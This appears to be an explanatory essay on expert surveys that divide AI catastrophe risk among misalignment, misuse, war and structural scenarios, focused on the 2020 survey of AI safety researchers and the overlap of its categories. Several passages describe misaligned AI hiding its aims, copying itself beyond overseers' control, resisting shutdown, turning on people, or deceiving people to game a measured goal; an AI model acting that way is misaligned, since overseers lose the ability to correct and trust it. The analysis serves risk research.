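# Expert surveys that split AI catastrophe risk among scenarios, and how to read them

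## What these surveys ask

Most surveys of expert opinion on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) ask only for the probability that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Some also ask what would cause such a catastrophe. They give experts a list of scenarios, such as an AI system that escapes human control, a terrorist group with an AI-designed pathogen, or a war between great powers, and ask them to put a number on each. People then cite the answers as shares, as in "experts put 40% of the risk down to misuse". The meaning of such a claim depends on how the question was worded, and the wording differs a good deal between surveys.

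The single number is nicknamed p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and notes that people disagree about what counts as doom. Some mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. An existential catastrophe usually means either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives a permanent dystopia as an example of such a loss.

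Some surveys set a lower threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a panel survey from mid-2026, defines a catastrophe as the death of over 10% of the world's population within five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) requires only more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. The threshold affects the total risk and can also change which scenario appears to have the largest share. For example, an engineered pathogen that kills two million people is a catastrophe under the second definition but falls far short of the first.

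### Four kinds of scenario

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan for artificial general intelligence, defines it as a system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. Its small-scale example is a model that gives confident answers that pass human checking even though the model knows they are wrong. A catastrophe requires more steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lays out the argument that some AI systems become capable enough to threaten humanity's existence, some of those develop goals at odds with human ones, they seek power to reach those goals, and humanity ends up permanently disempowered. Such a system might hide its aims from its overseers, copy itself to machines they do not control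 and resist every attempt to shut it down. Other writers call this worry "rogue AI" or "loss of control".

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do harm. Hendrycks and colleagues start with Aum Shinrikyo, a cult whose members released a poisonous liquid in the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoping to bring about the end of the world. The attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. An AI assistant that could guide non-experts through making a deadly pathogen would let such a group do far more harm. There is already a hint of this in chemistry. In 2022 researchers altered an AI system for designing harmless drug molecules so that it rewarded toxicity, and within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons.

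*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines war as AI-related conflict between great powers that causes catastrophic harm. For example, militaries might hand over more and more decisions to automated weapons because they react faster than people, until an accident sets off an exchange of fire that escalates before anyone can intervene. Not every author treats war as a separate category. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, counts an extinction-level war fought with obedient AI systems as a form of misuse.

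Structural risk comes from incentives or conditions, such as competition, that lead even careful and well-meaning actors towards harm. For example, every large company might automate its work and hand its decisions to AI systems because its rivals are doing so, leaving society dependent on systems that nobody really directs. No one in this scenario intends harm, and the AI systems may do just what their owners ask. A single company that held back would lose its customers without changing the outcome.

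### Where the division comes from

For years, people usually divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. An accident was any harm from a system behaving in a way nobody intended, with a self-driving car misreading the road as the standard example. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called this division the prevailing approach in the field and argued that it leaves out too much. They wrote that both categories draw attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Policy then focuses on that step too, with rules for users and engineers and punishment for culprits.

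Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example was the First World War. According to one prominent but contested interpretation, Europe's railways helped cause it because their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. The railways worked as designed and nobody misused them. Their AI example concerned nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI made it possible to track the submarines and mobile missiles that guarantee this ability, it would raise the risk of nuclear war even without being used in the fighting, because even a state with purely defensive aims would feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis.

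Surroundings also influence technology. An Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, though commentators had initially blamed its vision system. Engineers, who felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The death was plainly an accident in one sense, but better engineering alone would not have removed the pressure. To judge whether a risk is structural, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether changing one person's behaviour would have made much difference to it. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to know why the slope grew so steep than what set the snow moving.

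They called structure a "perspective" that complements the other two. Later authors list it as a category of risk, and whether it is separate from the others remains in dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues list malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs, and describe the race as the "environmental/structural" source of risk. Shah and colleagues list misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They divide the old accident category according to what the system knows. A system that overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance has made a mistake, while a system that knows its action goes against the developer's intent is misaligned.

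Other lists are shorter. The organisers of the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit focused on misuse and loss of control. The 2026 International AI Safety Report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, the report classes loss of control as a malfunction. Chin (2025) reviewed more than a dozen such overviews in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* and judged their choice of categories fairly subjective. Survey writers must pick one of these lists or make their own.

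### A share is a conditional probability

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. Take an expert who sees a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and who thinks that if one does happen, there is a 40% chance that misuse will have caused it. The 40% is the share. To get this expert's probability of a catastrophe from misuse, multiply the two:

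P(misuse catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × P(misuse | catastrophe) = 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04

The vertical bar means "given". So the expert estimates a 4% risk from misuse, a 6% risk from everything else on the list, and a 90% chance of no AI catastrophe.

The share alone doesn't show how worried the expert is. A colleague who agrees about the 40% but puts the total risk at 1% arrives at a 0.4% risk from misuse, and one who puts the total at 50% arrives at 20%. Experts who give different shares can also arrive at the same risk. One with a total of 50% and a misuse share of 8% gets the same 4% as the first expert.

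It is also easy to confuse the probability of misuse given catastrophe with the probability of catastrophe given misuse. The first assumes that a catastrophe has happened and is the chance that misuse caused it. The second is the chance that a particular act of misuse leads to catastrophe, which is far smaller, since criminals already use AI in cyberattacks that come nowhere near ending civilisation.

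Some surveys set a condition on the world before any catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely a catastrophe would be if AI capabilities advanced rapidly by 2030, and how likely if they advanced slowly, so the answers are not shares. The Institute also calculated a share. Each respondent gave one probability for a global catastrophe from any cause and another for an AI-related catastrophe, and the Institute divided the second by the first. The result is the part of all catastrophic risk that comes from AI. It does not show how the AI risk divides between misuse and other scenarios.

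### When the options form a partition

Shares divide up a whole, and so must add up to 100%, only if the list of options is a partition, meaning that every possible case falls under exactly one option. The age bands 0–17, 18–64 and 65 or over are a partition of the population, but "students, parents and pensioners" is not, because some people belong to two of the groups and many belong to none.

Shares can add up to 100% even when the scenarios overlap and leave some catastrophes out. Imagine 100 equally likely AI catastrophes, of which 60 involve misalignment and 40 involve misuse. If 15 involve both, then only 85 involve either, and the other 15 involve neither. The shares still add up to 100% because the 15 counted twice offset the 15 left out.

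Mixed cases like this are easy to imagine. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that recruits a malicious human to smuggle out its weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. They say that their four areas can overlap and don't cover everything. This isn't a problem in a safety plan, where a mixed case calls for both sets of defences, but in a survey that asks for shares, somebody has to decide where the mixed case goes.

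Survey designers close gaps between scenarios with a catch-all option, usually worded "other scenarios", and deal with overlap by adding exclusion clauses. If an option reads "misuse, except in a war", for example, respondents should count a wartime atrocity under war. The clause settles where to count the atrocity but leaves open whether the war or the misuse did more to cause it.

### Three forms of question

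In a constant-sum question the answers must add up to 100%. A specimen:

> *Suppose AI has caused an existential catastrophe. Divide 100% among misalignment, misuse, war, structural factors and other scenarios.*

Each respondent estimates how likely each scenario is, assuming that a catastrophe occurs. These conditional probabilities are shares of the total risk, so raising one means lowering another, and respondents have to compare the scenarios. The answers don't show how large the total risk is, so a respondent who thinks catastrophe nearly certain and one who thinks it a remote possibility can give identical answers. A 2020 survey of 75 AI safety and governance researchers asked for conditional probabilities of this kind.

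A separate-probability question takes each risk on its own and requires no total:

> *What is the probability that misuse of AI causes a catastrophe by 2030?*

Experts then answer the same question about misalignment, war and each remaining scenario on the list. Each answer is the plain probability of a catastrophe of that kind, comparable to the 4% in the example above. Saeri and colleagues used a version of this form in a Delphi study with 272 experts and 24 risks. In a Delphi study, experts answer in several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous ratings and reasons. The experts rated the risks within their expertise. For each risk, they judged the probabilities of five levels of harm, the worst of them catastrophic (University of Queensland, 2026).

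When a survey asks for a separate probability for each risk, the risks can overlap, so readers can't safely add the answers. Suppose an expert gives each of three catastrophes a 10% probability. The chance of at least one is 10% if the three always occur together, about 27% if they are independent (1 − 0.9³), and 30% if no two can occur together. Readers can't tell from the three answers alone which of these the expert believes. Saeri and colleagues give the same warning about their own figures, because they did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe and they expect the outcomes to be correlated.

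A single-choice question asks for the one main cause and no probabilities:

> *If AI caused an existential catastrophe, what would be its main cause? Choose one.*

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked AI language models a question of this type instead of human experts. In the prompt, Kauk listed the four categories from Hendrycks and colleagues, acknowledged that the causes can interact, and told the model to choose the most important driver anyway.

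When each respondent names a single cause, the published percentages are shares of respondents, though they look just like shares of risk. Suppose 100 experts all hold the same view: 40% misalignment, 35% misuse, 25% war. If they were asked to divide 100% among the causes, their average for misalignment would be 40%. But all 100 would name misalignment if they could pick only one cause, and a headline could then report, just as accurately, that 100% of experts regard it as the main danger.

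### Why people want the split

The main reason to split the risk among scenarios is that the remedies differ, and money and skilled people are limited. Shah and colleagues defined their risk areas by grouping dangers that call for similar defences. A developer can counter misuse by guarding the model's weights from theft, restricting access to dangerous capabilities and watching for suspicious use. To counter misalignment, it needs better ways of overseeing a model in training, and then safeguards that treat the finished system as an untrusted insider. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which no single developer can supply.

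Saeri and colleagues want their estimates to help decision-makers allocate limited resources. They cite ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, which advises ranking risks by likelihood-weighted impact (roughly, probability times severity) and allocating effort in proportion. If every scenario on a list ends in existential catastrophe, the impacts are close to equal and the ranking depends mainly on the probabilities. Shares are appealing because each scenario's share of the risk looks like the share of resources it should get.

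Efforts to reduce one risk can also lower or raise another, however. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that intense competition may make developers less likely to do enough work to avoid losing control of their systems, so a measure that slows a race could also lower the risk from misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. A system that faithfully does what people want may do so for people who want something terrible. Someone who attributes 80% of the risk to misalignment might readily accept that trade-off, while someone who attributes 80% to misuse might think the same techniques do more harm than good.

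## The 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers

In August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released, three researchers asked people working on AI safety and governance how an AI catastrophe would most likely come about. They published their main results the following June as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021). They kept a fuller version private but offered it to people who explained why they wanted it.

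Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described the first scenarios of AI catastrophe. Critics found fault with these, and other writers proposed different ones, mostly in blog posts that were less detailed than a book and without a journal's peer review. By 2020 it was no longer clear which scenarios the experts believed. The organisers ran the survey to find out, and hoped to learn which scenarios deserved closer study.

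### Who answered

The organisers wrote to 135 researchers and 75 of them answered, a response rate of 56%. Some worked independently, and the rest came from about a dozen organisations, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the funder Open Philanthropy. The organisers wanted people who had taken the time to form their own views about existential risk from AI.

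The respondents knew the arguments well, but they were also more worried than most. Someone who had looked into AI risk and found it far-fetched would probably not have taken a job at one of the surveyed organizations. So the results describe opinion inside a small community, and AI researchers in general might have answered quite differently.

### The scenarios on the list

Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, meaning one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. They then gave a probability for each of five scenarios and for "other scenarios". The organisers picked the five because they had been the most prominent in earlier discussions.

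The organisers called the first scenario "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's 2014 book. A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world, before anyone has time to notice the problem and correct it. The future then contains very little of what people value. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the survey, suggests two ways this could happen so quickly. AI systems slightly better than humans might speed up the research that produces their successors, or a vastly more intelligent system might need only about five times as much computing power as a human-level one. The organisers later regretted the name because Bostrom's book describes many other scenarios.

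Two more scenarios came from "What failure looks like", a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In the second part, training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence. Developers keep the systems that seem to do their jobs well, and a system that wants influence has reason to seem good at its job, since that keeps it switched on and gives it control of important resources. Things go smoothly until something unusual weakens people's ability to control the systems, and then many of them may turn against people at once. Humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.

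In the essay's first part, AI systems cause harm without rebelling, by pursuing goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a robot policeman ordered to reduce the crime rate. It makes crimes as hard as possible to report, then deceives anyone who might close the loophole. Once such systems run much of society, the official numbers can look excellent while the things they are supposed to track get worse. Humanity permanently loses some, though not necessarily all, of its influence over the future. The organisers added the condition that a catastrophe counts under Part 1 only if neither "Superintelligence" nor Part 2 also occurs.

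The war scenario is a war between humans that developments in AI make worse. To fit the description, the catastrophe must be one that would not have happened without those developments. Its proximate cause, the last decisive event before the harm, must also be deliberate human action, such as the use of nuclear or AI-enabled weapons. For example, a country might attack a rival because it expects the rival's lead in AI to become a decisive military advantage. A war that automated weapons start by accident doesn't fit this description well, because no one started it deliberately.

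In the misuse scenario, one or more actors intentionally misuse AI and cause an existential catastrophe. They could be terrorists with an engineered pathogen, or a dictatorship that uses AI to predict and crush dissent so effectively that nobody can ever remove it. The second exclusion clause, which belongs to this scenario, leaves out misuse in a war that would not have happened without developments in AI, so that respondents count such cases under war. Several pairs of scenarios can still overlap despite the two clauses.

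None of the five scenarios is purely structural. A respondent who feared that competition would push careful companies into handing society over to AI systems could count that risk under Part 1, if the systems were optimizing for the wrong measures, or under "other scenarios".

### How people gave their answers

The organisers asked respondents not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. This excludes some snap guesses, but it also means that the figures for different scenarios may come from slightly different groups of people. In later general advice on survey design, Clarke warned against requiring too much expertise, because people who have thought about a risk scenario at length are likely to take it more seriously. The one-hour rule requires little expertise, but it could have the same effect. Someone who dismissed the war scenario after ten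 minutes' thought would be left out of the war figures, which would raise the average.

Neither the published summary nor the organisers' later comments establish whether the six answers had to add up to 100%. They should if the options don't overlap and cover every possibility, since each probability assumes that a catastrophe has already happened. But several details suggest that the organisers did not enforce this.

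A respondent who skipped two scenarios, as the rules allowed, might have had no sensible way to make the remaining answers add up to 100%. The answer format may also have made this difficult. For the total probability of catastrophe, respondents chose from a fixed list of options, in steps of one percentage point between 1% and 10% and five points above that. If the scenario questions used the same list, respondents would have found it awkward to keep a running total.

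The averages also suggest that respondents' answers may not have had to total 100%. If everyone had answered all six questions and each person's answers had totalled 100%, the six means would total 100% too. The published means are 25% for "other scenarios" and between 15% and 18% for each of the five named scenarios, so they total between 100% and 115%, and reach 100% only if all five are 15%. This isn't proof, because skipped questions could push the total above 100% even if the organisers had required every complete set of answers to total 100%. It is safest to say that respondents gave conditional probabilities, which may or may not have been required to total 100%.

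### What the researchers answered

No scenario came out clearly ahead. The table gives the published averages.

| | Each of the five named scenarios | "Other scenarios" |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 10% to 12.5% | 20% |
| Mean answer | 15% to 18% | 25% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave some scenarios very high probabilities, which raise a mean far more than a median. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. A respondent whose answers added up to about 100% could have done so for at most one scenario, so at least five different people probably gave these high probabilities to the five named scenarios.

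Although these averages were similar, most of the 75 respondents had dismissed or nearly dismissed at least one scenario. Clarke and colleagues report that 96% of respondents gave at most 10% to at least one scenario, 89% did so for at least two and 64% for at least three. Just over half put two or more scenarios at 5% or below. Respondents must have disagreed about which scenarios were unlikely, because if they had all dismissed the same one, its median would have been much lower than the others.

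The interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentile answers, was between 15 and 31 percentage points for every option. It was 15 points for "Superintelligence", the scenario the field had discussed most. A quarter of respondents put that scenario at 5% or less and a quarter at 20% or more, so the two groups' estimates differed at least fourfold.

Clarke and colleagues also give the mean absolute deviation, which is how far the typical answer lies from the mean. It was 13 points for "Superintelligence" and between 9 and 18 points across all the options. They offer a yardstick for judging these numbers. Imagine six equal camps, each certain of a different option. Every option would then get 100% from a sixth of the people and 0% from everyone else, so its mean would be about 17%, and the deviation would be

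(1/6 × 83) + (5/6 × 17) ≈ 28 points

The real respondents were therefore a little under halfway to total polarisation on "Superintelligence", and further than that on some other options.

Respondents were also unsure of their own answers. The organisers asked them to rate their certainty from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die), and the median was 2. Even a respondent who gave a high figure, such as 70% for misuse, may have been ready to change it after an afternoon's discussion.

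The three scenarios with misaligned AI systems (the first on the list and the two from Christiano's essay) made up 50% of the median respondent's total. The organisers got this figure by adding each person's three answers and taking the median of the sums. It is well above the sum of the three separate medians, because medians don't add up the way means do. The organisers concluded that misalignment was still a common worry but far from the only one.

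Respondents seemed a little more worried about the dangers closest to their own work. According to Astral Codex Ten, which discusses the unpublished paper, people in government and policy gave somewhat more weight to war and misuse, while people in technical fields gave more to the failure to solve hard optimisation problems. The difference was roughly 10% against 15%, judging from the graphs. The post also calls it surprising that war and misuse did not rank highest, since people could destroy themselves with AI long before anyone builds the system in the "Superintelligence" scenario. Answers about different scenarios were at most weakly correlated, according to figures Clarke published after a reader asked, though Clarke thought the correlations might have been stronger without the one-hour rule.

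### The total risk, and a second poll

The organisers also asked how likely an existential catastrophe due to AI was. The median answer was 10% and the mean 23%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. For the next 50 years alone, the median was 5% and the mean 12%. The median was about 25% when the organisers asked respondents to imagine that the communities most concerned about the long-term future did no further work on AI safety and governance and stopped funding it.

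The 10% total includes wars, deliberate misuse and catastrophes that people survive, but Astral Codex Ten took it as the probability that unaligned AI will result in human extinction.

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. One question was how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. *Existential risk from AI survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports a median answer of 30% and a mean of about 40%. These estimates are higher than those from the 2020 survey, which is odd because the 2020 question also covered misuse and war and should have produced higher estimates.

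Some of the gap probably comes from who answered. Of the respondents who named an employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's poll worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the 2020 survey. Bensinger's MIRI respondents gave a mean of 80%. Bensinger had also approached OpenAI and DeepMind, unlike the 2020 organisers. Without the MIRI staff and the people who named no employer, the mean in Bensinger's poll was still about 28%.

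Bensinger also suspected that the answer options in the 2020 survey made low answers look normal, since fourteen were below 10% and only two were above 90%. Respondents may also have felt some social pressure. In the discussion under Bensinger's results, one respondent to the 2020 survey remembered feeling odd about giving 65% to things that reputable colleagues might put at 10%, despite believing that the answers were anonymous.

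### What people wrote under "other"

Some respondents who put probability on "other scenarios" described those scenarios, most of which had no public write-up at the time. Martin had access to all of the descriptions and grouped them by theme in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*.

Several scenarios concerned AI systems running infrastructure such as power, finance and transport, which might make society vulnerable to crises that spread from one system to the next. In others, values, institutions and human abilities gradually eroded, or bureaucracies of AI systems operated without human oversight. In some, AI systems superficially did what people had asked but caused harm that nobody had foreseen. In a few, AI made the world so stable that a bad social order became permanent.

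Many of these are structural risks in the sense used in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 essay. The 20% median for "other scenarios" therefore covered both unknown dangers and dangers that people could already describe but the organisers had left off the list. The published figures don't show how much was for each, because respondents gave one number for the whole category.

### How the organisers judged their own design

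The organisers tested the questions in about ten interviews before the launch. In each one, a tester filled in the survey during a call and said aloud whatever was confusing. The organisers revised the questions until the testers were mostly satisfied. Clarke found this far more useful than asking for comments by email. But the best testers were people the organisers also wanted as respondents, and few could be spared.

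Testers were good at finding flaws but bad at fixing them. Several times the organisers made a change that one tester had proposed, and the next tester asked them to undo it. One of these changes concerned whether the scenarios should be mutually exclusive. After the launch, several respondents objected that they were not, and Clarke agreed.

Clarke was more worried that respondents might have interpreted the questions differently. One respondent may reserve "existential catastrophe" for extinction while another includes any future that loses a tenth of its value. Respondents can also differ over which details of a scenario have to come true before a case counts. Such misunderstandings can't be detected from the data. Two people who agree about the future might give 10% and 40% for Part 1 because they draw its boundaries differently, and the organisers would record a disagreement. Some of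 the spread in the results may come from these differences in interpretation, though nobody can say how much.

Clarke thought sharper definitions would not have solved the problem, because the field had no widely accepted way of dividing up the possibilities. For the same reason, the survey also reached no clear conclusion about the arguments that motivate people to work on AI risk. The organisers had sorted these arguments into "general" and "specific" ones, but some respondents rejected or misunderstood the distinction.

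Clarke's main recommendation was to ask more free-form questions, such as what the major causes of a catastrophe would be and why, or to hold interviews instead. An interviewer can check that they and the respondent mean the same thing, and fix a bad question during the study. Several readers of the results found the answers to the survey's two free-form questions the most interesting part.

A survey specialist at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, agreed that open questions have advantages but warned that they can make the original problem worse. People who write freely may use different concepts and in effect answer different questions, so their answers are hard to compare or combine. Sorting the answers into categories takes a lot of subjective judgement. Researchers can fix the sorting rules in advance, but this again forces people's thoughts into preset categories, as the multiple-choice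 questions did.

Open questions also take time and effort, and they can worsen the answers to other questions because tired or annoyed respondents rush, skip items or give up. Those who give up are not a random selection, so the remaining sample is smaller and less representative. Marking the comment boxes as optional only partly helps. The specialist had seen many people write several very long comments and then complain about how long the survey took. The specialist suggested running two separate studies, for example interviews to find out how people think about the subject, followed by a survey with fixed questions.

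The organisers did not preregister the survey, so they had not committed in advance to particular hypotheses and methods of analysis. Clarke admitted to relying on staring at the results until something interesting emerged. The organisers rewrote their conclusions because reviewers found the first set flawed. These problems matter little for the medians and means, which just describe what 75 people answered, but they give more reason for caution about the choice of which patterns to report.

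### Whether anyone has repeated it

Clarke (2022), in *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, tried to produce a better list. The new list counts a war as a source of existential risk if it is severe enough to cause extinction or unrecoverable collapse, and only as a risk factor if it is a lesser conflict that destroys trust between countries, leaving humanity less able to deal with the next danger. Clarke did not find the list fully satisfying and conceded to a commenter that the boundary between sources and factors is fuzzy.

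No later survey appears to have used the 2020 design, so we can't tell how the same community would divide the risk today. When a social scientist asked in 2022 about similar surveys of other groups, Clarke pointed to the 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI researchers, which covered the overall probability of very bad outcomes but not scenarios in any detail. Räuker and Aird's 2023 survey was about goals for AI governance.

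The only evidence of change over time comes from the 2020 respondents' memories. Sixty-nine percent said they had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Some may have done so because they decided another catastrophe was likely to happen first, rather than because they found the scenario less believable.

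## Whether the categories exclude one another

The 2020 survey's organisers admitted that its scenarios overlap. A reader can find the overlaps by comparing the scenarios in pairs and looking for a catastrophe that fits both descriptions. "Other scenarios" can be left out of this comparison because it covers only catastrophes that fit none of the five named scenarios.

### The ten pairs

The five scenarios form ten pairs, and explicit clauses make three of those pairs mutually exclusive. Part 1 of "What failure looks like", the scenario about easy-to-measure goals, excludes any case in which one of the other two misalignment scenarios also occurs. For example, if systems optimizing for the wrong targets slowly gain influence over society and a single system then seizes power outright, respondents should count the case only under "Superintelligence".

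The clause that sends wartime misuse to the war scenario leaves a small overlap between the two categories. It applies to misuse in a war "that would not have occurred without developments in AI", while the war scenario requires that the *catastrophe* would not have occurred without them. Two countries might go to war over a border for reasons unrelated to AI, and one might release a pathogen that AI helped to design. The clause wouldn't apply, because the war would have happened anyway, so the case would stay under misuse. But the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without AI, so the case would also fit the war scenario. Clarke and colleagues probably didn't intend this overlap, and most respondents probably didn't notice it.

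A fourth pair differs in the number of AI systems, with one in "Superintelligence" and several in Part 2. This distinction can be unclear, because a system that copies itself onto a million servers could count as one system or as a million. Readers also blur it easily. In Astral Codex Ten's summary of the scenarios, the first had "one (or a few)" superintelligent systems, and the betrayal in the second could come from many systems at once or from one very important system, such as one that controls nuclear weapons.

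That leaves six pairs, each made up of a misalignment scenario and either war or misuse. No clause in the descriptions makes the two scenarios in a pair mutually exclusive, and it isn't hard to think of a catastrophe that fits both.

| Pair | A catastrophe that fits both |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" and war | A hostile system feeds two governments forged intelligence until they destroy each other, which leaves it in control |
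| "Superintelligence" and misuse | A dictator builds a system to conquer the world, and it conquers the world for itself |
| Part 2 and war | Influence-seeking systems have worked their way into both sides' command staffs, and in a crisis they mislead the generals into ordering the final strikes |
| Part 2 and misuse | Terrorists use AI to knock out power and communications, and in the chaos many influence-seeking systems stop obeying people |
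| Part 1 and war | Governments let systems that maximise a score for military advantage plan their strategy, and follow the plans into a nuclear war |
| Part 1 and misuse | A regime uses AI to crush dissent for good, and the systems chase reported loyalty until even the rulers no longer know what is going on |

The war description is also the only one of the five that requires a particular proximate cause, the deliberate actions of humans. If influence-seeking systems turn on their owners during a war and kill everyone, the case therefore belongs to Part 2, not war. But in the table's three war cases people give the final orders, so the cases meet this condition, and the misalignment descriptions have no similar condition that would exclude them. The organisers could have prevented this overlap by requiring that an AI system take the last decisive action in a misalignment scenario, though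 the three misuse pairs would still have overlapped.

The word "deliberate" is ambiguous too. An officer who launches missiles because a faulty warning system has reported an attack acts deliberately, though on a false belief. The survey also referred respondents for more detail to a research agenda, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), which covers a broader range of wars. It includes preventive wars, which a state starts on purpose because it fears losing an advantage, and inadvertent ones, in which a crisis escalates faster than people can manage. Respondents who had the agenda in mind might have counted an accidental nuclear war that others, going only by the survey's own sentence, might have left out.

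How much this matters depends on how likely the mixed cases are, and nobody asked the respondents that. Maxime Riché, commenting in 2023 on the summary by Clarke and colleagues, thought the overlap between the three misalignment scenarios and the other two did not look huge. That is possible, since many people who worry about a hostile superintelligence picture it acting alone, without a war or terrorists. But there is a general reason to expect mixed cases to be common.

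### Four labels for four different things

One catastrophe can easily fit all four categories because they describe different kinds of things. Misalignment is a property of an AI system, misuse concerns what a person intended, war is a kind of event, and structural risk has to do with incentives. Exclusion clauses can specify where respondents should count a mixed case, but they don't make mixed cases any rarer.

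Shah and colleagues come close to saying this about misalignment. They trace it to a flawed or incomplete specification of what the system should do, and point out that both are properties of the system itself, whatever its surroundings. In principle, an examiner could tell whether a system is misaligned on a given input by examining the system alone, without knowing whether its user was a criminal or whether there was a war on. To identify misuse, mistakes or structural risks, the examiner would also have to look at how people are using the system and what is going on around it.

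Four yes-or-no properties can combine in sixteen ways. In eleven of those combinations, a catastrophe has at least two of the properties and could go under more than one heading. These combinations aren't necessarily likely, but the properties do tend to occur together. For example, Dafoe thinks misalignment is probably a much greater danger if companies and countries are racing to build advanced AI, because safety work plausibly takes time and money that they would rather spend elsewhere. Such a race is a structural factor that makes misaligned systems more likely.

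One way to avoid the muddle is to classify everything by a single question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asks who or what bears primary responsibility: humans who use AI as a tool (misuse), AI systems that behave in unexpected ways (misalignment), or the interactions of a complex system (systemic risk). This is tidier, but the classification depends on what counts as "primary", and the paper acknowledges that the categories will overlap, as when misuse enables misalignment or systemic pressures amplify a single failure.

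Another way to keep categories from overlapping is to ask several questions separately. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) describes the AI Risk Repository, a database of 777 risks collected from 43 earlier classifications. The database records whether a human or an AI caused each risk, whether the cause was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after the system's release. The answers to each question exclude one another, and nobody has to decide whether "human" overlaps with "intentional" because they answer different questions. A survey could do the same, but it would produce a separate set of shares for each question, and none of them would be "the misuse share" that people like to quote.

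The overviews that Chin compares divide the risks in different ways. One splits existential risk into decisive and accumulative kinds, a distinction that cuts across all four labels. Whether "accident" includes a rogue AI also depends on the list. Another overview groups accidents with misuse and separates both from AI systems with misaligned goals, whereas the older division into accidents and misuse counted a misaligned system as an accident.

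### One war under each label

Suppose one of two rival great powers hears that the other is handing battlefield decisions to AI, so it deploys its own system before the engineers have finished testing it. War breaks out between them. The system mistakes a routine movement of missiles for launch preparations and advises an immediate nuclear strike. The president, who has four minutes to decide, follows the advice, and the resulting nuclear exchange ends civilisation.

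The motive is realistic enough. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. Shah and colleagues doubt that an AI system's honest mistake could do severe harm in most settings, but they make an exception for military uses, where competition may push people to deploy a system despite the risks.

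A respondent who classifies cases by the type of event will call this one war, and the 2020 wording supports that because AI made the war worse, the catastrophe would not have happened without AI, and the last decisive act was a president's deliberate order. If the president had authorized the system to launch by itself, the proximate cause would no longer be a human action and the case would no longer fit the war scenario, though little else in the story would have changed.

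A respondent who looks to the system to choose a category needs to know why it gave such bad advice. If the engineers trained it in war games that rewarded quick strikes, the fault lies in its training, and it was misaligned by the definition that Shah and colleagues use. In the 2020 list it would come closest to Part 1, since a war-game score is easier to measure than a stable peace. If instead the system didn't know that the missiles were on their way to be serviced, for example, it made a mistake, and the 2020 list had no option for mistakes. An investigator might need months with the system to tell which explanation was right, and survey respondents have no system to investigate because they are imagining a war that hasn't happened.

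Whether the case is misuse depends on the definition. For Shah and colleagues, misuse means that a user causes harm against the developer's wishes, so this case doesn't qualify, because the state used the weapon for the purpose its contractor intended. The Center on Long-Term Risk defines misuse risks much more broadly, as existential risks from human decisions and actions rather than from autonomous AI. That definition would cover this case, since people decided to rush the system into service and to carry out the strike.

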